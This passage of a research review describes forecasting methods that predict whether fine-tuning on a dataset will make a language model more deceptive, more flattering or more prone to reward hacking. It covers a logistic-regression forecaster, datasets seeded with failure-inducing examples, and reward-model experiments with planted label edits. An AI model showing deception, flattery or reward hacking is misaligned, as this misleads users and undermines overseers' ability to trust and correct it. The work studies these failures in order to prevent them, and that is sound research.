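Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, use the training examples to forecast whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a particular failure, such as deception or flattery, significantly more common. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, including reward hacking. For the final test, they held out the five strongest models and a set of datasets, so each forecast was for a new model and new data.

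A language model first reads a sample of the dataset and reports any harmful patterns. A second reading of that report scores how strongly the data push towards each failure. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

- how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards it;
- the dataset's strongest push towards any failure;
- how often the target model shows the failure before fine-tuning.

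When the failure increased in only one of two cases, the forecast ranked that case higher 80% of the time. Leading language models that made the prediction directly were right only 48% to 65% of the time. According to Chen and colleagues, the regression relied almost entirely on the strongest push towards any failure. It may therefore work largely by recognising generally harmful datasets, which is less useful for predicting the particular habit a policy will learn.

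Many of the datasets also contained examples that the researchers wrote to cause a failure, sometimes mixed into ordinary data at rates of 10% to 50%. The skews in real preference data are usually subtler. More importantly, supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, so there is no reward model whose errors a policy could learn to exploit. The study measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecasting signals to filter a real dataset, scores on these questions usually improved, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

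### The missing link

The covariance forecasts predict the policy's behaviour from the measured scores of the edited reward models. They do not cover how labels produce those scores, and would work equally well if nobody knew which labels had been used. The forecasts held for 200 training steps when the target was the amount of formatting or length, and for about 30 when it was the gap under the planted edits.

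The planted edits also show that labels control the scores only loosely. Shifting the labels by 4 points should have changed the value of headers or list markers by 1.85 standard deviations on the scale used in training. The change was only 0.61 to 0.99 when measured on answers from policies before reinforcement learning, and for list markers it was only 0.20 to 0.49 on answers from the six starting policies. The change was in the expected direction every time, but its size depended on which answers the researchers used to measure it, even though they had written the labels to produce this change.

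None of these tests used label noise, label variance or quality spread to forecast a policy's behaviour. The number of pairs came closest to being a useful predictor, because among the Qwen-based reward models, more pairs meant a smaller gap. But the Llama-based replacement narrowed the gap less than the smaller Qwen-based replacement did, even though both learned from the same number of pairs from the same pool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues correctly predicted this difference from both reward models' scores on the policy's own answers.
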